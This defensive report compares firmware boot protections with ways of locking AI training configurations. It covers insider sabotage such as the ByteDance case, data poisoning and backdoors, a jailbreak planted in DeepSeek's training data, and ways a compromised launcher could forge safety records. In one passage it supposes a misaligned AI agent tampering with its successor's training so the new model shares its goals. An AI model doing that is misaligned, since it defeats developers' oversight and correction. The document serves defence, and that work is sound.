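| Protection | Only a signed update, or a person at the machine, can change it. Nothing can bypass the check or install an older version with a known weakness. | Changes go through defined interfaces, which check that the new values are well formed. An administrator authorises them. Factory defaults get the same protection as code. |
| Detection | A root of trust checks the hash or signature before other code runs. Corrupting the firmware must not also corrupt the detector. | The device checks the data before using it, against valid values or a stored hash. A timer that notices a failed start can help or stand in. |
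| Recovery | The device can obtain an authentic copy and verifies it before restoring it. An attack on the main copy must not make recovery impossible. | The device keeps a backup elsewhere, protected at least as well as the original, and can return to factory defaults. |

The protections in the data column are weaker for a practical reason. Only the manufacturer needs to change firmware code, so a signature check can reject any code the manufacturer hasn't signed. But owners and operating systems have good reasons to change settings. Checking that settings are well-formed will catch a boot order that refers to a device that can't exist, but not one that starts the machine from an attacker's disk. According to the draft, malicious software may make changes that are "well-formed, but incorrect". Many settings in a training configuration, such as a step size or a data list, can also be valid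 but wrong.

The draft also lets a device treat its settings as "known good" after it restarts successfully with them. This is a reasonable way to check that the machine works, but it is a poor test of security because an attacker will generally choose settings that let the machine start.

Real products use several mechanisms to protect firmware, detect corruption and recover from it. *Signed Recovery* describes how the open-source UEFI code EDK II does this. Signed updates and Intel BIOS Guard protect the firmware, while Intel Boot Guard and a further check of the remaining firmware detect corruption. If they find any, EDK II can load recovery firmware after verifying its signature. Without this signature check, an attacker could deliberately damage the main copy and supply a malicious replacement.

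### LoJax and firmware without working protection

In September 2018, the security company ESET (2018) reported the first firmware implant it knew of outside demonstrations and leaked documents. The hacking group Sednit, also known as Fancy Bear, had written a malicious module into a computer's flash chip at least once. The group used the associated malware, LoJax, against a few government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe.

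The attackers used three programs. The first collected information about the machine's settings, the second read out the firmware, and the third added the module and wrote the result back. If the chipset blocked writes, the third program tried to exploit a known flaw in older chipsets. Properly set register locks on a more recent machine would have stopped it.

The module put malware back onto the Windows disk every time the computer started, so reinstalling Windows or replacing the disk did not remove the infection. The owner had to manually rewrite the flash chip with a clean image for that exact motherboard, or replace the motherboard.

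ESET at first recommended Secure Boot as a defence but corrected the advice two weeks later. Secure Boot checks programs that come from outside the flash chip, and this module was inside it, among the code that does the checking. Boot Guard starts checking one step earlier, in hardware, and ESET judged that a machine with properly configured Boot Guard would have refused to start. That would have detected the problem, but the owner would still have needed a clean copy of the firmware to get the machine working again.

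### Faults in Apple's boot ROM

Apple's boot ROM can't be rewritten, so malware like LoJax can't install itself there. In September 2019 the researcher axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for an error in that ROM. In a notice for the CERT Coordination Center, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion list the affected chips as A5 to A11, which covers iPhones from the 4S to the X. The ROM code kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, which let an attacker run their own code before any signature check took effect. Apple could not send out a fix. According to the notice, the only certain remedy is to replace the device.

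The design also limited the damage. An attacker has to connect the phone to a computer and put it into a special mode, and a restart removes the effects because the attacker, like Apple, can't write to the ROM. The attacker also can't access data protected by Apple's separate security processor without the owner's passcode or fingerprint.

Apple's next chips, the A12 and A13, also have a boot ROM flaw that cannot be patched. On June 18, 2026, the research firm Paradigm Shift published an exploit for it called usbliter8, as Charlton (2026) reported for MacRumors in *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* traces the flaw to a fault in the USB controller combined with a wrong setting in the ROM, which together let a connected device overwrite memory that the boot code is using. The ROM appears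 to have the correct setting from the A14 on, but owners of the older devices can only get rid of the flaw by replacing the device.

Both exploits need the phone to be in Device Firmware Update mode, which exists for repair. When the phone's software no longer starts, this mode lets the ROM accept new software over USB. The ROM therefore has to contain USB code, which is complicated, handles untrusted data and can never be corrected. Leaving the repair mode out makes the permanent code smaller, but it also means more devices can't be repaired.

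### Test keys and leaked keys

Verified boot moves much of the risk from the code to the private key. In 2024 the firmware security company Binarly found that many computers had a Platform Key whose name contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". These were test keys that a firmware supplier had provided for development, and computer makers had often forgotten to replace them with their own. The private half of one had leaked publicly the year before. Anyone who had it could authorise their own entries in Secure Boot's lists, and Secure Boot would then approve their code.

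CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) points out that no program ever checked the warning in the test keys' names, because the firmware only compares keys with those in its own database. The supplier Phoenix told CERT/CC that every independent firmware vendor had, at some point, had a customer who failed to replace test keys.

Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, estimate that around 10 per cent of firmware is affected. *PKfail* (2024), a set of conference slides on the discovery, reports that 791 of the 10,095 firmware images people uploaded to a public test, about 8 per cent, contained an untrusted key. Neither collection is a random sample of the world's computers, but the two figures are close.

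PKfail could be repaired because firmware can replace a Platform Key. Microsoft and its partners released a tool for doing so, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected device among those released that year. A leaked Boot Guard key is hard to replace because the hash of the corresponding public key is burned into the machine. In April 2023, criminals stole data from the computer maker MSI that included four private Boot Guard keys, which affected 116 of its devices. Two years later, Matrosov and Pagani were still finding new firmware that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys. The permanence that makes Boot Guard effective against malware like LoJax also leaves a maker with almost no remedy if its private key leaks.

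Google's security team found that AMD processors protected their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, with an example key printed in a NIST publication instead of a secret key. An attacker with high privileges could therefore forge updates that the processor accepted.

A manufacturer that uses fewer keys can guard them more easily, but losing one exposes more machines. Acer used six different Platform Keys in all the firmware that Matrosov and Pagani examined, while Lenovo used far more.

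### BlackLotus and code that was approved but flawed

An attacker doesn't need a stolen key if the manufacturer has already signed a program with an exploitable error. BlackLotus, malicious software that takes control before Windows starts, brought its own copy of a genuine Microsoft boot program with a known error. The firmware ran the program because its signature was valid, and the attacker then exploited the error. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) confirmed that this worked on machines with Secure Boot on.

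Microsoft had fixed the boot program in January 2022, more than a year earlier. But as ESET explained, nobody had added the old, flawed versions to DBX, so a machine with the fix installed would still accept them.

Revocation was slow because it can do a lot of damage. The flaw affected many boot programs still in use, including those on installation discs and backups. Once a machine's firmware blocks those programs, the discs can no longer start the machine. When Microsoft published revocations, it advised customers to test thoroughly before applying them and warned that even reformatting the disk would not undo them, because the revocation list, DBX, is stored in the firmware's memory.

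The revocation list, called DBX, also has to reach every device maker. Matrosov and Pagani found that the UEFI Forum's online copy was missing entries that Microsoft's copy had, so makers who used the Forum's copy remained vulnerable to a publicly known attack for more than six months. They also found another Microsoft-signed program with a flaw, now listed as CVE-2025-3052. Signed training configurations could have a similar problem. If a developer approves a scoring program and later finds that it rewards unsafe answers, the old signature will remain valid until somebody revokes it.

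### Physical interference with the signature check

The attacks described so far exploit mistakes in code or key handling. An attacker with physical access to the device can also make correct code give the wrong result, using a technique called fault injection. A signature check ends in a comparison, and briefly disturbing the processor's power supply, clock or reset signal at that moment may make the processor skip the comparison or misread the result.

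In 2011 hobbyists published an attack of this type on Microsoft's Xbox 360 games console. A pulse on the processor's reset line, too short to restart it properly, sometimes made a hash comparison pass when the hashes differed. The console then ran code that Microsoft had not signed. Most attempts failed, but a small added circuit could repeat them until one worked.

Designers respond by making the processor repeat important checks, adding random delays that make an attack harder to time, and building in sensors that detect abnormal voltages. These measures make attacks harder but not impossible. The draft of SP 800-193 leaves physical security largely to the machine's owner. That is usually adequate for a server in a guarded building, but it doesn't protect a console in the home of somebody who wants to modify it.

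### Renewing Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Most Windows PCs from the past 15 years rely on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. These expired in 2026, which made it necessary to renew part of the root of trust on a huge number of machines in use, from many makers. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-21265*, which reproduces a Microsoft advisory, gives the dates.

| 2011 certificate | What it signs | Expiry in 2026 |
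|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | Changes to DB and DBX | June 24 |
| Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA | Other companies' boot loaders and add-in card firmware | June 27 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | The Windows boot program | October 19 |

In 2023, Microsoft created replacements for the Secure Boot certificates that expire in 2026. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) describes how it distributed them to supported PCs in regular monthly Windows updates. Some machines first needed new firmware from their maker, who might no longer provide any. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* says that unsupported systems would not get the new certificates, including Windows 10 machines without paid or extended updates after October 2025.

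The hierarchy of keys made this harder than an ordinary update. Replacing the Key Enrollment Key takes approval from the holder of the Platform Key, normally the computer maker. Without a usable Platform Key, nobody can give that approval in the normal way. In May 2026 a user on a Microsoft forum mentioned this problem with virtual machines running on VMware's software. Another participant complained that the new certificates had existed long before Microsoft began distributing them widely, which left administrators discussing the basics four months before the deadline.

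Microsoft warns that defects in some firmware can make certificate updates fail or behave unpredictably. Its advisory, released on January 13, 2026 according to STAR Labs (2026), rates this as a medium-severity security flaw with no known attacks. A fault in the code that accepts new keys stays harmless for years because nobody uses that code until the old keys expire.

The expiry dates passed without a mass failure, largely because expiry has limited effects. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) states that a PC without the new certificates still starts and gets most Windows updates, but can't receive new protections for the start-up process, including corrected boot programs and additions to DBX. Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026), published on the day the last certificate expired, told its Portuguese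 readers that most PCs would keep working as normal. Five days later, Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, also reported that machines without the 2023 certificates still start but no longer get boot corrections.

Letting PCs that miss the renewal keep starting was the right choice for their owners, who would otherwise have had millions of unusable computers. But it means a PC can miss the renewal without anyone noticing, and its protection then gradually weakens as researchers find new flaws. It is unclear how many PCs are in this state.

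Adding the new certificates also doesn't remove the old ones. A PC that accepts both will still run an old, flawed boot program with a 2011 signature, which is what BlackLotus needed. Closing that gap requires adding the 2011 Windows certificate itself to DBX, which would also affect old discs and backups. The forum user in May understood Microsoft's guidance to mean that this would happen during 2026. So far the renewal shows that an industry can replace keys at this scale if it has years of notice and tolerates stragglers, but withdrawing trust from the old key is harder.

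### A small fixed part, signed updates and a recovery copy

Firmware makers have largely settled on keeping a very small part of the start-up code permanently fixed and allowing signed updates to replace the rest. They also keep a separate copy for repairs if an update fails or an attack damages the code.

The fixed part needs to do little more than check a signature and find the recovery copy. Any other function could contain an error that only new hardware can remove, as happened twice with the USB code in Apple's ROM. Makers also have to decide whether to put the public key in the fixed part. Being able to update the key lets them recover if the matching private key is stolen, but it also gives attackers another target. The draft of SP 800-193 allows either choice and encourages makers with a permanent key to plan for the private key's disclosure. One way is to use a hierarchy, in which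 the permanent key signs only a few working keys and otherwise stays in a safe. A maker who loses a working key can then revoke it and issue another.

The recovery copy may be in a second flash chip, in a hidden part of the disk or on a server. It needs its own protection, because an attacker who can overwrite both copies can leave the machine with no clean copy to restore. It also needs updates, because otherwise the machine may restore the same flaw that let the attacker in and be broken into again, a cycle the draft warns about. Automatic recovery is faster when an attack hits thousands of machines at once, while manual recovery lets an administrator save the altered firmware as evidence before overwriting it.

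Settings need a recovery plan that does not depend on the settings themselves. If an attacker corrupts the recovery instructions too, the device may restore the wrong thing or nothing. The draft therefore suggests building a fixed order into the code: try the last state that worked, then an earlier saved one, then a copy from the organisation's server, and finally the factory defaults.

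## What does a training configuration contain, and who has tampered with one?

Before developers can lock a training configuration, they have to list its parts and work out how each one affects the model. The parts sit in several systems, and different teams edit them. A PC's boot code, by contrast, occupies a known range of addresses on one chip, so the PC's maker can set the controller to protect exactly that range.

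### The parts and what a small change can do

Training code calculates the updates to the parameters. Much of it comes from libraries such as PyTorch, which are collections of code that many programs share. The small model described earlier moves its parameter w against the slope, from 1 to 1.8 and on towards 3. If somebody changes the minus sign in the update formula to a plus, the first step takes w to 0.2, and every later step moves it further from the right answer. Engineers would soon notice the growing error, but they could easily miss a change that affects only a few examples or an occasional step.

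The data list names the files the model trains on, and filters remove unwanted documents from them. A filter might give each document a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain instructions for making a weapon, and drop everything above 0.5. Raising that limit to 0.9 changes one number in a settings file, but it lets in every document that scored between 0.5 and 0.9.

In later stages of training, the objective often includes a reward function, which gives each of the model's answers a number. For example, the reward might be helpfulness minus harm, with harm multiplied by a penalty weight. If a cautious answer scores 6 for helpfulness and 0 for harm, and a reckless one scores 9 and 5, then with a penalty weight of 1 the cautious answer gets a reward of 6 and the reckless one gets 4, so training favours the cautious answer. If the weight drops to 0.5, the reckless answer's reward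 rises to 6.5 and training favours it instead.

Behaviour guidelines describe in ordinary language how the model should respond. They affect the model's parameters indirectly, when people or another model judge answers against them or when developers write training examples to match them. Changing "must refuse" to "should usually refuse" in one sentence can therefore shift thousands of judgements, and an automatic check would find nothing wrong with the new sentence.

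Learning settings include the step size, the number of steps and the seed, a number from which the program derives its random choices, such as the order of the examples. In the small model, a step size of 0.25 makes w alternate between 1 and 5 forever. Cutting the number of steps in a safety stage is harder to notice, because the model still works but has had less training in refusing harmful requests. A different seed usually makes little difference to quality, but if nobody has recorded the seed, engineers can't repeat a failed run exactly to find the cause.

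Scoring code grades the model's answers in both training and tests. If it counts an empty answer as a refusal, a model that crashes on half the questions in a safety test will look very cautious.

Release thresholds determine which checkpoints a developer can release. Suppose a developer accepts harmful answers to at most 1 per cent of 1,000 test questions. A checkpoint that gives 30 harmful answers fails, but it passes if somebody raises the limit to 5 per cent. Raising the limit doesn't change the model's parameters, but the public gets a model that the developer would otherwise have held back.

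Companies organise all this differently, so the table gives typical arrangements.

| Part | Where it usually is | Who can usually edit it | Part of the safety configuration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and libraries | Code repository, with installed copies on the training machines | Project engineers and machine administrators | No, but a change can undo safety training |
| Data list and filters | Settings files in the repository; the data itself in shared storage | Data teams; for public web text, anyone who publishes online | Safety examples and filters for dangerous material |
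| Objective or reward function | Code repository, sometimes with a separate model that produces the rewards | Researchers who run the later stages | Penalties for harmful answers |
| Behaviour guidelines | Shared document or repository | Policy and research staff | Yes |
| Learning settings | Settings files, notebooks or the command that starts the run | Whoever starts the run | The length and order of safety stages |
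| Scoring code | Code repository, often a separate one for tests | Research and testing teams | Safety graders and safety tests |
| Release thresholds | Policy document, sometimes also a settings file | Senior managers | Yes, for safety tests |

Locking only the safety configuration would leave the model exposed, because someone who can't edit the guidelines could still change a library that every stage of training uses.

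### Weak points in the systems that hold it

IBM's X-Force Red team attacks companies' systems at their request to find weaknesses. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes attacks that he and his colleagues have carried out on clients' machine-learning systems. All of these attacks rely on a valid password or access token, which attackers commonly find on shared drives, internal wikis and employees' computers, or in public code repositories.

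One stolen password often leads to others because the systems are connected. Data scientists work in notebooks, which combine notes with runnable code, and some of these contain passwords for other services in readable form. The rented cloud machines that do the computing may hold more passwords, along with copies of the training code. Companies commonly set these machines to fetch the latest code from the repository and run it automatically, so an altered file can take effect without anyone looking at it.

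After training, the parameters go into storage, and a registry lists the versions that are ready for use. An attacker can use the registry to find models worth stealing or replacing. In one scenario Hawkins describes, an attacker could replace a registered model with an account that could write to the storage but only read from the training service. Some model files can contain code that runs when a program loads them, so a replacement can also compromise the machine. The largest AI developers may guard their systems better than these clients did. But even a perfectly locked training configuration wouldn't stop somebody from swapping the parameters afterwards.

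### The ByteDance case

The best-known accusation of tampering with AI training concerns Tian Keyu, a Peking University student who was an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024. According to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), ByteDance accused him in an internal notice that November of attacking a research project's training jobs in June and July by writing and altering code. The company said he did it because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources.

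According to rumours on Chinese social media, the attack involved 8,000 graphics processors and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated", as Rogelberg reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024). The company also said the intern's actions had not affected its commercial projects or its large models.

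ByteDance then sued Tian in a Beijing district court. According to TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology companies, it sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, noted that legal action against an intern for such a large sum is unusual in China. TechNode also reports that Tian had repeatedly denied involvement.

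Tian has since admitted to part of it. In a podcast in October 2026, he said he had used a program to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days. He said he did this because that intern had been taking computing resources from colleagues and shutting down their work. He denied touching anyone else's experiments and rejected the word "poisoning".

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages as an intern, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). The court rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

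Former colleagues dispute Tian's account. Within hours of the podcast, they published a statement alleging that he had disrupted training from March to July 2024 and damaged an image-generation project and a video project. They allege that he altered learning settings, library code shared by many machines, and a parameter file that one project relied on, and that he made the results look like random faults. 虎嗅网 reports five named witnesses and 凤凰网 reports three. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to these wider allegations when 凤凰网 published them, and the reported ruling does not settle them.

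According to the statement, the team found the altered code by chance on July 30, when someone investigating a problem with a training job noticed modified library files on one machine. By then the team had spent months looking for the cause, and in the worst period colleagues in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took shifts around the clock.

Sabotage is hard to recognise because large training runs often fail for innocent reasons. 虎嗅网 cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, almost eight a day. If the allegations are true, the altered files were installed copies of a library, so reviewing the project's own code would not have revealed the change, but comparing the files' hashes with those of the original library would have.

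In a separate case, a Beijing court sentenced an engineer to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay his company just over 204,000 yuan. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) describes it as the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), which gives the same compensation and is apparently about the same man, reports that he deleted 89 terabytes of company data in 17 hours to make room for private work. If so, he did the damage without particularly wanting to change a model.

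### Grok's system prompt

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's code review, and xAI did not say who had made it.

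A system prompt is text that a company gives a finished model along with each user's message. It changes the model's input but not its parameters. In the small example, w stays at 3, but the output rises from 6 to 15 when the input changes from 2 to 5. The Grok incident was therefore a change to a deployment setting, and no lock on Grok's training configuration could have prevented it.

Other deployment settings include the tools a model may use and the filters on its answers. Changes to these settings take effect as soon as the company deploys them, and the company can reverse them just as quickly by restoring the old version. Tampering with a training configuration takes longer to have an effect and is harder to undo. It alters the parameters the model learns, so correcting the configuration file afterward does not repair the model. The developer has to return to a checkpoint from before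 the change or train again.

Both kinds of setting need a review process that nobody can skip. xAI had a process for prompt changes, but somebody could deploy a new prompt without going through it. An attacker could similarly bypass the signature check on the ASUS computer mentioned earlier.

Attackers can also affect later training through a deployed model, because companies use conversations and users' ratings to improve their models. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn that attackers could coax a model into bad answers and then rate those answers highly. This might gradually shift the behaviour of later versions, even if the attackers never access the developer's systems.

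### Who might want to tamper with training

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. Intelligence services have money, skilled staff and knowledge of unpublished software flaws. They might, for example, want an enemy's autonomous drones to ignore any target with a certain marking. The main deterrent is the diplomatic damage from getting caught.

Insiders already have access and know where monitoring is weak. Some may work for a foreign state, while others act out of ideology or a personal grievance. Banerjee and Aarne rate an insider attack as moderately likely, because the threat of prosecution deters some insiders. They are especially worried about executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. The temptation would be greatest after a sudden jump in capability, when a chief executive might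 secretly train a very powerful model to serve their own interests. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents, though none involved AI. Executives are hard to stop with any lock that relies on signatures, because they can order an employee to sign.

A misaligned AI agent, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might also tamper with the training of its successor so that the new model shares its goals. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time probably could not do this but might soon be able to, and models have improved quickly since then. Misaligned agents would have plenty of opportunities, because AI companies already use models to write code and want them to automate AI research.

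Terrorist groups might also try, but they have less money and skill, so Banerjee and Aarne expect them to succeed less often than states. They leave out ordinary cybercriminals, who can earn more from ransomware or theft with less effort.

The publicly known cases do not match this ranking well. ByteDance accused an intern with a grievance, and Banerjee and Aarne describe only one successful attack on a model, which a lone security researcher carried out. This is weak evidence against the ranking, though, because a competent intelligence service would try to keep its attacks secret.

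### Why theft gets more attention

Computer security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping systems running). Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI companies and governments neglect integrity. Outages immediately cost a company revenue, so it has a strong reason to prevent them. RAND, an American research organisation, has studied the theft of parameters in detail, including who might steal them and how to defend against it. No equivalent study exists for tampering, although tampering would also damage a company's reputation.

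Computer makers have mainly protected boot code against tampering. Many PCs let software read the firmware freely, and most of the protections control who can change it. AI companies' greater emphasis on preventing theft makes some commercial sense. Parameters are expensive to produce, and a company that loses them to a rival bears the loss itself. If somebody tampers with a model, its users may suffer much of the harm, and the tampering can go unnoticed for a long time.

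### Data poisoning as the main route

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Performance tests usually reveal sabotage. Subversion can be harder to find, for instance when it is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain phrase or situation triggers.

They expect attackers to rely mainly on data poisoning, or planting harmful examples in the training data, for both purposes. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, uses huge amounts of public text, so an outsider can contribute by publishing something. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. But an outsider can't control whether planted text survives filtering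 or has the intended effect.

Post-training, the later stages that shape how the model behaves, mostly uses private data, so poisoning it usually requires an insider. An insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet this data less strictly, because they are more alert to poisoned data from the public internet than from their own staff.

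Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to the parameters a lower priority because these are easier to detect. Random changes, for instance, make a model suddenly worse than its last saved checkpoint, but somebody has to compare the two to notice. Tian's former colleagues say that the altered parameter file caused problems until a researcher downloaded a fresh copy, and that even then nobody suspected sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about an attacker replacing all the parameters with those of a separately trained model, and recommend signed checkpoints as a defence.

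Their report leaves out faults planted in the training infrastructure to slow development, although they find such attacks plausible. The ByteDance accusations largely describe this kind of attack, so code and libraries deserve as much protection as data.

Data poisoning also limits what a lock can achieve. If somebody approves data that already contains poisoned documents, the lock preserves them, and every repeat of the run trains on them again. Reviewers are unlikely to find them by reading samples, since 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor in one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite.

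## How would a training configuration be locked?

Firmware makers keep a small part of the start-up code fixed and let signed updates replace the rest. An AI developer could lock a training configuration the same way. The fixed part would be a launcher, a small program that starts training runs and that the people who train the model can't alter. The replaceable part would be a manifest, a signed list of the hashes of everything a run may use. The launcher would start a run only if its files match the manifest. This needs no new cryptography, and existing systems already do parts of it.

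### Freezing the files and signing the manifest

The developer first copies every part of the configuration to storage that nobody can overwrite. Banerjee and Aarne suggest write-once drives for training data. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit that publishes security advice, points out that some datasets contain only web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of links to images. The content at a link can change or disappear, so the developer has to copy the images as well as the links.

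Settings that somebody would otherwise type when starting the run have to go into a file. Libraries go into a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. If somebody altered an installed library, as Tian Keyu's former colleagues allege he did at ByteDance, the image's hash would change.

A program then hashes each file. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so 100,000 data files need only 3.2 megabytes of hashes. The program can also hash that list, so that the manifest needs only one line for the whole dataset. The manifest also contains a version number and the hash of the run's starting checkpoint. The version number lets the launcher reject outdated manifests, as devices with rollback protection reject old firmware. According to Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, developers split the training of large models into several runs, and between runs they examine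 the model and choose new data. Each run therefore needs its own manifest.

Finally, several people sign the manifest, each with a private key on a separate device. The launcher contains the matching public keys. If it requires two valid signatures out of three, a thief with one key can't start a run.

### What the launcher does

The launcher checks the signatures and the version number. It then copies the files to the storage the run will use, hashes the copies and compares the hashes with the manifest. Like the code in a boot ROM, it has to check the copies rather than the originals.

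The training machines must refuse jobs from any other source. Otherwise somebody could start a run without the launcher.

Once the files match, the launcher attaches them to the training machines as read-only storage. The storage system rejects every write, which is safer than letting a monitor restore altered files afterwards. A separate storage server should enforce this rule, because an administrator of a training machine could reattach a local disk as writable. The run also shouldn't have access to any other data. Google warns that attackers might use a training job with too much access to tamper with data for future models.

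During the run, the launcher records every start, stop, refusal and exception in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so a changed entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next, much as a changed event log no longer matches a TPM register. Somebody who controls the whole log could still rewrite it from the beginning, so a second team should keep a copy.

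Checkpoints need signatures too, because they usually contain only the parameters and no record of where they came from. For each checkpoint, the launcher signs a short note containing the checkpoint's hash, the manifest's hash, the step number and the previous note's hash. Before a restart, the launcher checks that the checkpoint on disk matches its note, which stops somebody from swapping in a separately trained model. The program that releases models can run the same check and apply the scoring code and safety thresholds from the manifest. The note shows which manifest the launcher used, but it doesn't prove that the run produced those parameters.

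### What has to stay changeable

The parameters can't be read-only, because training changes them. Every step changes their hash, and nobody knows the correct values in advance, so, as Banerjee and Aarne note, there is no stable reference hash to check against during training. The launcher can hash each checkpoint only after the run has written it.

Several other things also change as the run proceeds.

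| Changeable part | Why it changes | What can still constrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Every training step adjusts them | Signed checkpoints |
| Optimiser state (running averages of recent slopes, which help set the next step) | It depends on all the steps so far | The launcher signs it along with the parameters |
| Position in the data and state of the random-number generator | The run needs both to resume without repeating or skipping examples | The manifest fixes the seed and the order of the data |
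| Step size | It usually follows a schedule, and engineers sometimes lower it when a run becomes unstable | The manifest fixes the schedule and a range for manual changes |
| Logs | They describe events as they happen | The run can add entries but not edit them |

A separate reward model also consists of parameters, but they don't change while it scores another model's answers, so it belongs on the manifest with the other fixed files.

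Banerjee and Aarne would ideally keep a record of every training step, including the parameters before and after it and the examples used, but they expect this to require too much storage. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so saving one copy for each of 100,000 steps would require 200,000 terabytes. Saving a checkpoint every few hours is feasible, but it leaves no direct record of the parameters in between.

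### Cutting the safety examples from 5 per cent to 0

Suppose a late stage of training uses 200,000 examples, and a settings file reserves 5 per cent of them, or 10,000, to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. An engineer changes that setting from 0.05 to 0.00. The training program fills the gap with ordinary examples, so the run takes just as long and nothing looks wrong.

If the engineer edits the file after the signers have approved the manifest, the launcher finds that the file's hash has changed and stops before the first training step. If the engineer also puts the new hash into the manifest, the signatures no longer match. Once the run has started, the storage server refuses the edit. The engineer could instead leave the share at 5 per cent and replace the 10,000 safety examples with small talk, but then the dataset's hash no longer matches.

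If the engineer makes the change before anybody signs, the hashes give no protection. The launcher will enforce a share of 0 per cent as strictly as it would have enforced 5. Only the signers can catch this, so they need to see how the new manifest and its files differ from the last approved version. Otherwise, they could easily miss one changed line among 3,000 others.

The result is worse if the engineer also controls the launcher. They can delete the comparison, start the run with no safety examples, and have the launcher write the approved manifest's hash into the log and the checkpoint notes. The developer would then hold signed evidence of safety training that never took place. Measured boot has the same weakness if an attacker replaces the code that takes the first measurement.

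The launcher and the training machines therefore need different administrators, and the launcher's code has to be short enough for people to review. The launcher's administrators can also test it by submitting a manifest with a wrong hash and checking that the launcher rejects it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar test for data filters, in which the developer plants known malicious samples and checks whether the filters remove them. But an attacker could alter the launcher to ignore a mismatch in a single file, and most wrong-hash tests would miss that.

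### Systems that already do part of this

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype of a controlled training platform. Engineers send it a model, a dataset and settings, but they can't log in to its machines or run their own code there. The platform trains the model in a read-only container without administrator rights. It then hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a list of them, called an AI bill of materials. The list refers to a second signed record in the in-toto format, which comes from an open-source framework for documenting each step in producing software. Anyone with the platform's public key can check whether a dataset or model is the one on record.

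In the evaluation, the platform detected unauthorised changes to all the files it had recorded. Hashes are designed to do this, so the time they add is the more informative result. Producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. However, the timing tests ran on a single machine and varied the number of passes through the data, not its size, and larger datasets take longer to hash. At 1 gigabyte a second, one machine would need more than a day to hash 100 terabytes, which is tolerable before a run that lasts months, and a hundred machines sharing the work could finish in about 17 minutes.

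The restrictions are a bigger obstacle than the overhead. The prototype handles only certain prediction tasks on tables and images, and it supports only one library, TensorFlow. Engineers can't use their own training scripts, because code they control could falsify the record. A company whose researchers keep inventing new training methods would find that hard to accept. The launcher design allows custom code if the signers approve it first, but they then have much more to read. The prototype also accepts poisoned data if the format is valid, and it signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole it could forge any record.

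AIBoMGen also doesn't require anyone to approve the settings. If the engineer submitted a run with no safety examples, the platform would train the model and sign an accurate record of the run. Like measured boot, it produces evidence for someone else to act on.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that acts on such evidence. A model's producer writes claims about its data, code, libraries and settings in the in-toto format and signs them with Sigstore, an open-source signing system. The claims include the model's hash so that nobody can attach them to a different file. Before a model, dataset or software package enters training or deployment, the gate checks the claims and allows, blocks or quarantines it.

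In one example, a team downloads another organisation's checkpoint for fine-tuning. The checkpoint has no signing identity, and its file format can run code when a program loads it. The gate quarantines the file and lists what is missing. If the team then loads the file in an isolated environment and its code tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block it.

Tan and colleagues have published a design and a plan for testing it, but no results yet. They plan to count a step of an attack as covered if it triggers at least one of the gate's policies. A high coverage score would therefore show that the gate detects attacks, but the separate record of its final decisions would be needed to tell whether it stops them. They also acknowledge that the gate can't reliably find subtle backdoors.

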